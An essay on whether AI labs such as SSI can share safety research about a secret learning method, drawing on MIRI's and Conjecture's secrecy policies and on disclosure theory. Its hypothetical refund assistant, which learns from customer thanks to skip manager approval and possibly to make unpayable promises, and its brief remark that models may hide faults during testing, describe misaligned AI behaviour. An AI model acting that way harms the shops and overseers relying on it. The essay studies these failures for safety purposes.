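# Can a Lab Share Safety Research on an Unpublished Learning Method Without Revealing the Method?

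## A lab with a learning method nobody else has seen

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company founded in June 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people that still does what its makers intend. Sutskever had been chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had earlier helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition network that led to much of the later progress in machine learning. Fortune (2024) reported that SSI would work from Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and that its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles."

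SSI writes on its website, "We approach safety and capabilities in tandem." Capabilities are what a system can do, and safety concerns whether it does what its developers intend. The company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. If the lab works this way, its safety results and its discoveries about learning probably come from the same experiments, and it would struggle to share one without revealing some of the other.

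SSI has so far published neither its learning method nor its safety research, which makes it a good example of a problem any AI lab could face. Suppose a lab finds a new way for machines to learn and then finds out how such machines go wrong. Publishing the safety results may show rivals how the method works, but keeping them private leaves everyone else doing safety research on a different kind of machine.

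### What SSI has made public

SSI has said very little publicly. By December 2025 its news page, *Updates* (2025), had two entries. The first announced $1 billion of funding in September 2024, and the second announced in July 2025 that Gross had left and Sutskever was now chief executive. According to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, investors put in another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $5 billion in July 2026. The company has roughly 50 employees and no product.

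The public has only hints about the research. Fortune (2025) quoted Sutskever as saying he had found "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on." In a joint announcement, Nvidia (2026) and SSI wrote that the lab had spent two years on "a new research direction" and that Nvidia had invested after a rare look at the work. Both companies have a financial interest in that description, and it commits them to nothing specific. The public evidence supports the modest claim that SSI believes it has something new and that an investor that saw some of it was willing to fund it.

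Sutskever came closest to explaining the silence in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He argued that current models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice. Patel asked how developers would have to rethink training to achieve something similar. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them." He added that human learning points to some principle of machine learning, but that "circumstances" made it hard to discuss in detail.

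He did not say in that answer whether the circumstances were competition or danger. The difference matters for safety findings because a lab that keeps quiet to protect its commercial position is asking the public to accept a disadvantage for the lab's benefit. If it keeps quiet because others might misuse the method, it can at least claim to be protecting the public too.

In August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at another SSI investor, Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to what would be the most important model release of the year, but he did not name the model. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, repeated an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The Chinese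 technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), linked these claims to SSI, while noting that the company had published no research results in two years. A month earlier, SiliconANGLE, in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), had also found no notable models or papers from SSI.

Globes went further in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), reporting that unnamed experts think SSI's model changes its own internal settings while it reads a document, which researchers call test-time training. The claim is unconfirmed, SSI has not commented on it, and the experts may have been guessing.

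Around October 2026, some twenty-eight months after SSI's founding, FutureSearch still found no model, product or paper from the lab. In August it had put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 at 38%, and it now cut that to 8%. It gave a 42% chance that SSI shows the public nothing through the end of 2028. Its next most likely outcome, at 30%, is that a research publication or demonstration comes first, partly because a technical report lets a lab show progress without releasing a model. That reasoning suits a lab whose methods are already familiar, but when the method is secret, a detailed report could reveal more than a model that people can only question through a web page.

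Sutskever's position on releases has softened. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", but he had come to put more weight on releasing AI in steps, because people find it hard to imagine a powerful system until they see one. That is a reason to show people the system, but SSI could do so without explaining how it learns.

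### What a learning method is

A learning method is the way a system acquires its abilities, during training and, for some systems, afterwards. It has four main parts. The architecture is the layout of the network, meaning which parts feed into which. The objective is the score that training is meant to improve. The data are what the system learns from. The update rule determines how each piece of experience changes the network's weights, the numbers that govern how the network responds.

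Developers build today's large language models in two broad stages. In pre-training, the network predicts each next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the update rule shifts the weights to make the right answers a little more likely. Sutskever described this to Patel as a recipe in which scaling up computing power, data and network size together improves the results. Companies like it because they know roughly what their money will buy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers set the model a problem, the model takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution, and a grader scores the result. That score is the training signal for every step. In the simplest version, the model learns nothing from an attempt until the attempt is finished.

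Some changes to this recipe are modest. Sutskever's example was the value function, a component that estimates partway through a task whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a model with a good value function could similarly learn from a wrong turn long before it had an answer to submit. But Sutskever thinks developers could get the same results without a value function, only more slowly. A value function would save a great deal of computing and produce much the same sort of system.

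A new paradigm is something bigger, a method different enough to change how developers build most systems. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was one. Sutskever said its inventors used no more than 64 graphics chips from 2017 for any single experiment, which he guessed was equivalent to about two chips from 2025. So a company of 50 people could conceivably have a paradigm of its own. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only as people tested it with more and more computing power, and he asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from an idea that breaks when scaled up. Sutskever agreed about the history and replied that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others. Such a lab may still hold its idea for a long time before it knows how good the idea is, and its early safety findings will also come from small systems.

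Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after people have put it to use, is the clearest example of how a method could depart from current practice. A continual learner would change its weights as it worked. A standard language model's weights stop changing when its developers finish training. When a user gives the model a document, Globes explains, the text sits in a temporary window and disappears when the conversation ends. A product may save notes and feed them back in later, but this does not change the network that reads them.

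Sutskever described such a system as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a brilliant, eager student who knows rather little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel added that many copies of one model could each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned, which human workers cannot do.

Safety testing normally assumes that the weights examined before release are the same ones users will get. A continual learner would break that assumption because its weights would keep changing with use. A month after release, the copy in a law office and the copy in a hospital could be two different systems, neither of them tested. If the copies pool their learning, a bad habit picked up in one place could reach all the others.

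The goal of continual learning is public. Researchers have worked on it for decades, and Sutskever talked about it at length in the same interview in which he declined to discuss how a machine might learn as people do. But a lab can keep secret its method for achieving that goal, such as an update rule that lets a system learn on the job without losing what it already knew. An unpublished method here means one known only inside the lab that found it, even if everyone knows its purpose.

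### Five kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is any result about how a system fails, why it fails, or how to detect or prevent the failure. Such findings come in several kinds, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose an assistant handles refunds for online shops and updates its weights every night using that day's conversations.

- An observed failure is a record of what went wrong and under what conditions. At release, the assistant always asks a manager before it refunds more than $200. After three weeks of work it skips the question in one case out of five.
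- The cause of a failure is the explanation for it. The lab traces the lapse to the nightly update, which counts a customer's thanks as a sign of success. Customers give thanks for quick refunds, and asking a manager is slow, so every night's changes wear the habit down a little.
- A measurement tool detects a failure or shows how bad it is. The lab writes 400 test requests, puts them to the assistant each morning and compares the answers with those it gave at release.
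- A remedy prevents the failure or repairs it. The lab mixes some of the original training examples about asking permission into every nightly update, and the lapses nearly stop.
- A general theory covers a whole class of systems. The lab's mathematicians prove that, under certain assumptions, any system that learns only from its users' approval will eventually lose a restraint that most users dislike, whatever its architecture.

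A typical research paper reports a failure, measures it, offers an explanation and tries a fix, so a lab that wants to publish some kinds of finding and withhold others has to divide up a single piece of work. A rival lab that hears only about the skipped questions can look for the same fault in its own system, but it would have to work out the explanation and the fix for itself.

### The choice and its two costs

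If the lab publishes, a rival may work out the method. That would shorten the lab's lead time, the months when only the lab has the method. Lead time is worth money. It may also help safety, if the lab would use those months to make its system safer before a more hurried competitor builds one. SSI writes that its business model insulates safety and security from short-term commercial pressure, which suggests that it would care more about the safety benefit than the money. Its backers may disagree, as Globes reports that some are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

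Withholding the research mostly harms people outside the lab. Academics, government testers and other companies keep studying systems whose weights stay fixed after training, and their tests and remedies may not work on a system that keeps changing. Nobody independent can check the lab's claim that its safety work is ahead of its capabilities. If the method leaks, or a competitor finds it separately, others will run such systems without knowing what faults the first lab had found in them.

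Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the usual term for the danger in publishing. The paper defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Checking a finding more carefully does not reduce this risk, because the harm comes from the finding being right. Bostrom's categories include general ideas as well as detailed data, so a hint that some approach works can be a hazard even without instructions for using it. They also include a company's loss of intellectual property to a competitor. A lab could therefore correctly call a safety finding an information hazard when only the lab itself was at risk. The term does not indicate who would be harmed, how badly, or what good the same information might do if others had it.

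A lab has four broad options, and it can choose different ones for different findings. It can withhold its safety findings for as long as the method is secret. It can publish them in full and accept that rivals will learn something from them. It can publish them in part, for instance by describing the skipped questions and the morning test but leaving out the nightly update. Or it can show its findings, and perhaps the system itself, to a few trusted outsiders who agree to keep the details confidential.

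## The case for keeping safety findings private

The fullest argument for withholding safety research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

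MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained the decision in *2018 Update*. His position was a little like SSI's, because MIRI was looking for a new learning method. It wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that people could understand and control more easily than gradient descent, the technique behind the update rules that train almost all of today's neural networks. But Soares did not expect the resulting algorithms to distinguish cat pictures from other pictures anytime soon. SSI's investors presumably hope for more than that, so some of his reasons apply to SSI better than others.

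### MIRI's reasons

Soares worried mainly that nobody can tell in advance which insight will help others build more capable systems. MIRI wanted to resolve basic confusions about what intelligence and goals are, and clear concepts often have uses their discoverers never imagined. It may take five or ten years to see a concept's implications. He therefore treated many alignment ideas as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless" and was prepared to delay publication for a very long time.

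Delaying publication also keeps a lab's options open, since publication can't be undone. Soares expected MIRI's future staff to be better at judging which findings to develop and whether to share them with everyone or only with other closed safety groups. He admitted that waiting has drawbacks: other researchers get less time to build on a result, and they may waste effort finding it for themselves. Waiting can also do permanent harm if a new method spreads and causes accidents before its inventors describe its faults.

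Soares also argued that privacy helps researchers think. "We need our researchers to not have walls within their own heads," he wrote. Staff who expected to publish tended to avoid an idea until they had considered where it might lead, which they seldom had time to do. When MIRI held retreats at which everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely, since they could worry later about whether to release an idea. The evidence is only the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's, but the mechanism is believable. The effect would be fairly strong at SSI, which says it works on safety and capabilities together.

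Soares also thought that early results were of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists could safely ignore them until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's work was at a similarly early stage. Writing it up would take time from research, and many readers had misunderstood the papers MIRI had already published. This argument is much weaker for a lab with a working system. If a refund assistant stops asking permission after three weeks of use, anyone building a similar assistant could use that finding immediately.

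Soares also acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to hire researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and that keeping secrets would take effort. He expected most of these drawbacks to apply in full, but he still expected a significant net gain in the speed of research. SSI seems to have avoided the funding problem, since it has raised billions of dollars without publishing anything. It cannot as easily replace criticism from people who have no stake in the company.

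### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Two comparisons from mathematics show what Soares feared. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so small errors can build up during a calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number *x* lies between *a* and *b*, and neither bound is negative, its square root lies between √*a* and √*b*. Given the bounds 4 and 9, the computer returns 2 and 3. When a bound's root is not exact, the computer rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true answer stays between them. The user learns how large the error could be, but the calculation gets no faster, so discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up the multiplications that neural networks depend on.

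The people who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability theory, and researchers still use it to reason about their algorithms. The theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, though, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares wanted MIRI to spread insights like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but he was much less sure that publishing an insight like probability theory would do good. A researcher with a new idea may not know which kind it is.

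A single piece of work on a new learning method can include both kinds of research. The lab's morning test of its refund assistant resembles interval arithmetic because it shows how far the assistant has drifted but does nothing to help it learn. The lab's explanation of the drift is riskier to share. The reason nightly updates wear away the habit of asking permission may also be the reason they wear away useful skills, and that knowledge would be very useful to a rival trying to build a continual learner. Soares's argument therefore supports withholding the explanation much more strongly than withholding the test. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a network, raises the same difficulty.

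Soares noted that the worry would be smaller if existing techniques were already close to producing human-level AI, because new theoretical ideas would have little time to change how people built it. He thought this possible but did not want a policy that was safe only if it were true. A lab whose new method already works has even less reason to rely on this argument, because rivals could adopt the method straight away.

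Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, extended the case to nearly every idea about AI, treating each as potentially dangerous to spread. Leake argued that building a superintelligence that does what people want is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that the people attempting the easier task are more numerous and have more money, so a published idea will mostly reach people who use it to advance capabilities. But the effect of publishing also depends on what readers can do with the idea. The morning test would give a capabilities team almost nothing, however many of its members studied it. MIRI's policy at least allowed staff to release such a result.

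### Conjecture's written rules

MIRI explained why a lab might keep research private, and Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out how the AI safety company would do it. Under the policy, staff mark each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to particular groups. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must agree. Staff should assume that anything they make public will stay public.

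Conjecture kept secrets even from most of its own employees because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the chance that they all keep it is *pⁿ*. With 30 people, that chance is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 4% at 90%. With about 50 people, the size of SSI, it is roughly 60% at 99% reliability and 8% at 95%.

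The policy's examples of hazardous information include code or a theory that would help people train networks faster. The policy also covers the fact that Conjecture is using, or is merely interested in, a training technique that others have already published, because Conjecture reasoned that its interest would draw attention to the technique. By that standard, a safety paper that named the update rule behind a failure would be a leak even if the rule had long been in textbooks.

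### What the large labs do

Sutskever was defending secrecy long before he founded SSI. In January 2016, soon after helping to start OpenAI, he emailed his colleagues about an article on a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. He wrote that if such a jump came, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk, who had co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, replied "Yup", according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), which quoted the emails in response to a lawsuit by Musk.

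OpenAI's post ends its quotation from the email just before a parenthesis that VentureBeat printed, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". He therefore gave a safety reason for sharing less later and a business reason for staying open until then. By 2018, OpenAI had made the safety reason official in its charter, where, as Axios reported, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it decides case by case, weighing a paper's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities.

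Google DeepMind seems to have tightened its publication rules mainly to stay ahead of competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers said that DeepMind had held back papers showing Google's own models performing worse, as well as research on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

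Nolan's August 2026 follow-up, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, mentioned no loosening of the rules but suggested that Sutskever had been right about recruitment. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that the data company Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder pointed out that the losses coincided with the new publication rules. They also coincided with very generous offers from rivals and low morale at the lab, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

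### What came of MIRI's private research

When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences. There is little data so far, and it is not encouraging.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. One MIRI employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called a research push from 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

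The project's failure does not prove that MIRI was wrong to keep its research private, since ambitious research usually fails and nobody ran a public version of the same project for comparison. But the promised gain in speed was not enough to make the project succeed, and outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct because they have never seen the technical details. If MIRI had published its failed approaches, other researchers could at least have avoided them.

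*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes in more detail a smaller MIRI project that Soares loosely mentored in 2022 and 2023. Kwa blamed its poor results mostly on the team's inexperience, difficulty communicating with Soares and a lack of concrete problems to solve, but he also thought the team had been too secretive. Soares kept most of his detailed thinking from the team because it was close to capabilities insights. Before the team could share an idea of its own, it had to discuss at length which parts came from something Soares had told them, which discouraged sharing altogether. When Kwa finally talked to an outside researcher, he heard enough criticisms that he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. A lab whose safety findings all come from one secret method could easily end up in the same position.

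In the comments, Kwa tried to estimate the risk. He guessed there was a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he put the chance that it would spread at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. Together, these give a risk of roughly 2% to 8%. Earlier, when he had more faith in the methods, he would have said 7% to 22.5%. Soares replied that he thought some of his ideas might speed up capabilities, but that this was very different from being confident that any particular one would. "Most ideas don't work!" he added. That is a fair defence of caution, but it also means that much of what a secretive lab protects will turn out to be harmless.

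MIRI's experience also complicates the claim that secrecy helps people think freely. A researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that staff were told not even to ask one another what they were working on. This is one person's account, and others have disputed parts of it. Still, secrecy helps researchers think only if they can talk to one another, and rules like Conjecture's limit what colleagues can share with each other as well as with outsiders.

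MIRI later became more open. Commenting on a 2017 document by Yudkowsky that MIRI had originally kept private, a staff member described "a push to share a lot of our models". In 2024 the institute announced a change of strategy that it had begun the year before. It now thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and put most of its effort into public communication and an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This reversed its priorities from 2018, when Soares had justified the secrecy policy partly by arguing that MIRI's strength was research and that others could handle outreach. MIRI did not say that its secrecy had been a mistake, and an organisation can warn the public about AI while keeping its technical results private.

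### Telling caution from commerce

Outsiders can't tell whether a lab is staying silent to protect the public or to protect its profits. Musk agreed in 2016 that OpenAI did not need to share its science. By 2024 he had sued the company, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that if a finding would help a reckless developer, it is dangerous whether or not the lab profits from withholding it. This is true, but outsiders cannot see the finding, so they have to rely on the lab's assessment of the risk. A lab that profits from silence has a reason to overestimate that risk.

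A better reply is that a lab can bind itself to rules that would make little sense if it only wanted profit. Conjecture's policy covers information that could advance capabilities and expressly excludes information that would only hurt the company's reputation. Employees must admit, if asked directly, that they are following a policy of withholding information. Conjecture published the rules so that others could hold it to them, and it planned to give outsiders a say in what it released. These safeguards were incomplete, because Conjecture had not yet confirmed who the outsiders would be and nobody else could check how staff applied the rules. But they gave critics specific commitments to cite if the company broke its word.

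The most telling evidence of why a lab keeps findings private is how it treats those that would embarrass it without helping a rival build anything. Hiding them suggests that the lab is worried about sales, because a lab worried about capabilities would have little reason to. The reports about DeepMind look bad by this standard, because a paper showing that Google's models perform worse would teach rivals little about training better ones. Google was also slow to publish safety documents it had promised. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how developers built and tested a model, and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). SSI has no product to be embarrassed about yet, but it could publish a disclosure policy now without revealing anything about how its systems learn.

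## The case for publishing safety findings

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less but expected "sharing safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. It also committed to getting other developers to adopt safety research. Its chief executive left out the promise to share when he restated the company's aims in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems before going further.

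The year before the charter, Nick Bostrom explained why a lab might treat the two kinds of research differently. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that sharing source code and scientific ideas could make the race to build advanced AI dangerously close. A developer with a working system might need six more months to build and test the controls for it. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if its rivals have the same algorithms, it may lose the lead to someone less careful. By contrast, he wrote that sharing ways to make AI safe "seems unambiguously good", provided that this did not lead developers to reveal too much about other things.

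A lab with an unpublished method may find that condition hard to meet. Bostrom thought the right controls might depend on the details of the system. If so, a lab could not fully describe the controls without describing some of the system. His argument therefore supports publishing most clearly when a finding reveals little about how the system learns.

The economist Li Gan has since questioned whether sharing capability research must speed up the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled *N* labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value.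 With three labs and Gan's values of *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would have to count all the danger its research added. The threshold would then fall to *r*, or 0.25%, and the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

But this works only if all the labs publish everything at once. Gan notes that delays, private research and foreign rivals would weaken the effect, and that publishing safety findings is a different policy with different effects. If SSI published its method while its competitors kept theirs secret, the competition would continue and Bostrom's worry would still apply.

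### Errors that insiders miss

Bostrom thought secrecy might harm safety work more than capabilities work, even though it keeps outsiders from contributing to either. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about capabilities, since they can see when a program writes bad code. They can deceive themselves about safety for much longer, so outside critics are more useful there. Outsiders may also care more about safety than a company's own staff do, because everyone benefits from it and the company cannot easily charge for it.

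Bostrom acknowledged that an unusually altruistic, safety-minded group might lose focus by letting others in. He added that most groups would think they were unusually altruistic whether or not they were. SSI could easily claim to be such a group, but its staff would be the wrong people to judge that claim.

In the refund example, the lab designed its morning test to catch the assistant failing to ask for permission. Someone who runs a shop might wonder whether an assistant that learns from customers' thanks may have started promising refunds that the shop will never pay, because promises earn thanks too. The lab's staff could run their test every morning without noticing this problem.

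In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that outside checks should become routine. Navaie points out that a safety claim is usually a claim that something will not happen, which a few successful tests cannot establish, particularly if an advanced model can hide its faults during testing. Navaie therefore wants researchers to be open about their methods and invite others to try to prove them wrong, but would let them restrict hazardous or commercially confidential details.

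In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. The sample is so small that up to 28% of alignment papers could still cite such checks, and a paper cannot cite a replication that comes after it. Even so, the result suggests that publishing a paper does not ensure that anyone checks it, which slightly weakens the case for publication. A lab that wants outsiders to find its mistakes may have to pay them to review its work.

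Without published evidence, the public has little to go on except a lab's reputation. In October 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Outsiders cannot test that statement or a lab's denial of it. If the lab with the refund assistant published its morning scores, a regulator could at least ask why they fell in the third week. SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities gives a regulator nothing similar to ask about.

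### Warnings for other labs

Other labs may arrive at the same method independently and would then probably run into the same faults. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that labs should tell one another about accidents and near misses to avoid repeating them. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead adds that exchanging alignment methods would reduce duplicated work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. Felstead mainly worries that labs will avoid such exchanges for fear of breaking competition law.

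Some of the largest labs have started anyway. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* described talks among the three competitors. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said they did not need an antitrust exemption and pointed to aviation, where companies have long helped one another with safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body could pass a remedy to the biggest developers without anyone publishing it. But SSI is not one of the three founders, and academics and smaller companies would still need to learn of the remedy some other way.

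A remedy protects people only if the developers of the systems they use have adopted it. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, made a similar point in a letter to former colleagues, arguing that Anthropic's safety standards would have limited reach without trust and communication between rival labs. EconoTimes reported the letter in December 2026 in *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*.

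Gan did not model sharing safety findings, but one of the paper's calculations gives a rough idea of how much it could help. Suppose that sharing made every month of safety research yield 25% more knowledge at every lab. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But better safety also makes speed less dangerous, so the labs would race faster, and the chance would fall only to 66%. The extra speed would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. The 75% starting point is an assumption, so the proportions matter more than the exact percentages.

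### Why disclosure works for software

People who favour publication often point to software security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The coming publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure by outsiders has improved security in several industries and greatly sped up the release of fixes. *FLARE-AI* also warns that the process gets harder when one flaw affects several AI systems, because all their makers have to coordinate.

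Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, doubted that this lesson applied directly to AI research. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied, much as software researchers would, that bad actors could build their own version and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that others could do so. Altman now says the fear was misplaced.

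Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed judging each disclosure by whether it helps attackers more than defenders. They broke that judgement down into several factors:

- **Whether attackers would learn it anyway.** They might discover it themselves or hear it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, since everyone could use it. Researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.
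- **Whether attackers can use it.** They have to understand the research, and they may need money or skills that a paper cannot supply. Knowledge meant for defence can also help an attack, as when the design of a detector shows people how to evade it. Publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply an idea but could not have come up with it.
- **Whether defenders can use it.** Defenders may also have known already, or be unable to apply what they read. If the disclosure is only a warning, its value depends on how many people then start looking for a solution.
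- **Whether a fix exists and spreads.** A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of the system's basic design. Even a good fix does little if millions of people have to install it by hand.

Software does well on nearly all of these. Flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers would probably discover many anyway. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it cheaply, although a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Burglars could use the method immediately, but owners could fully fix the problem only by giving up master keys.

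Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often be more like the locks. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Automatic detectors are only a partial defence. The developers of Grover, a system that generates fake news, found that after they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. The defenders may also be companies like Facebook, which could have found the same insight on their own, while many attackers could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases.

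Openness has benefits unrelated to security, including letting outsiders see what labs are doing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warned that withholding research can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups. They suggested that people who disagree about publication often hold different beliefs about how large the risks are, whether withholding would reduce them, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive.

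Safety findings may resemble software flaws more than the cases that worried Shevlane and Dafoe, because the fault is in the AI system, which its developers can change. Their appendix covers this situation by replacing attackers with careless users of a technology. For a lab like SSI, these would mostly be rival labs rushing their work. Repairs could still be difficult, since a failure caused by the learning method itself may require a different method.

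### A failure and a remedy

Publishing a safety finding can reduce the risk from a careless rival even if it makes the rival more likely to get the method. Let *a* be the chance that the rival ends up using the method if the lab publishes nothing, and *d* the chance that its system then causes serious harm. Publishing may raise *a* to *b* and lower *d* to *e*. It reduces the overall risk if *be* is less than *ad*. Suppose a warning halves the chance of harm from 10% to 5%. If the rival had a 30% chance of using the method anyway, publishing reduces the risk as long as that chance stays below 60%. If the rival's chance was already above 50%, publishing cannot double it, so the warning always reduces the risk. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that the rival gets the method sooner, but it shows why both sides care so much about how long secrets last.

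The framework mostly supports publishing the observed failure. A rival cannot build a continual learner from the news that a refund assistant stopped asking permission after three weeks. A lab that already has one could respond to the warning by resetting its assistant to the original weights every two weeks. Otherwise, it might not notice the problem until it had lost money. If shops are already using the assistant, however, a fraudster would learn exactly when to request a $500 refund, so the lab should warn the shops and arrange a repair before it publishes, as is customary in software.

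The remedy, mixing original training examples into each nightly update, is harder to judge. Developers whose systems stop learning at release have no use for it, but it might be very useful to a rival trying to build a continual learner, because it could also preserve the skills that make the system valuable. A careless rival could adopt it for that purpose and leave out the examples about managers. Publishing would then raise *b* and hardly lower *e*.

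The lab could immediately publish a different remedy, such as payment software that refuses any refund above $200 until a manager enters a code. Any shop could install the software, whatever its assistant had learned, and a rival would discover nothing about the nightly update from it.

The best time to publish the training remedy is probably when another lab has a similar system, since that lab would need the remedy and would learn less about the method from it. But if that lab is just as secretive, the first lab may not find out that the system exists.

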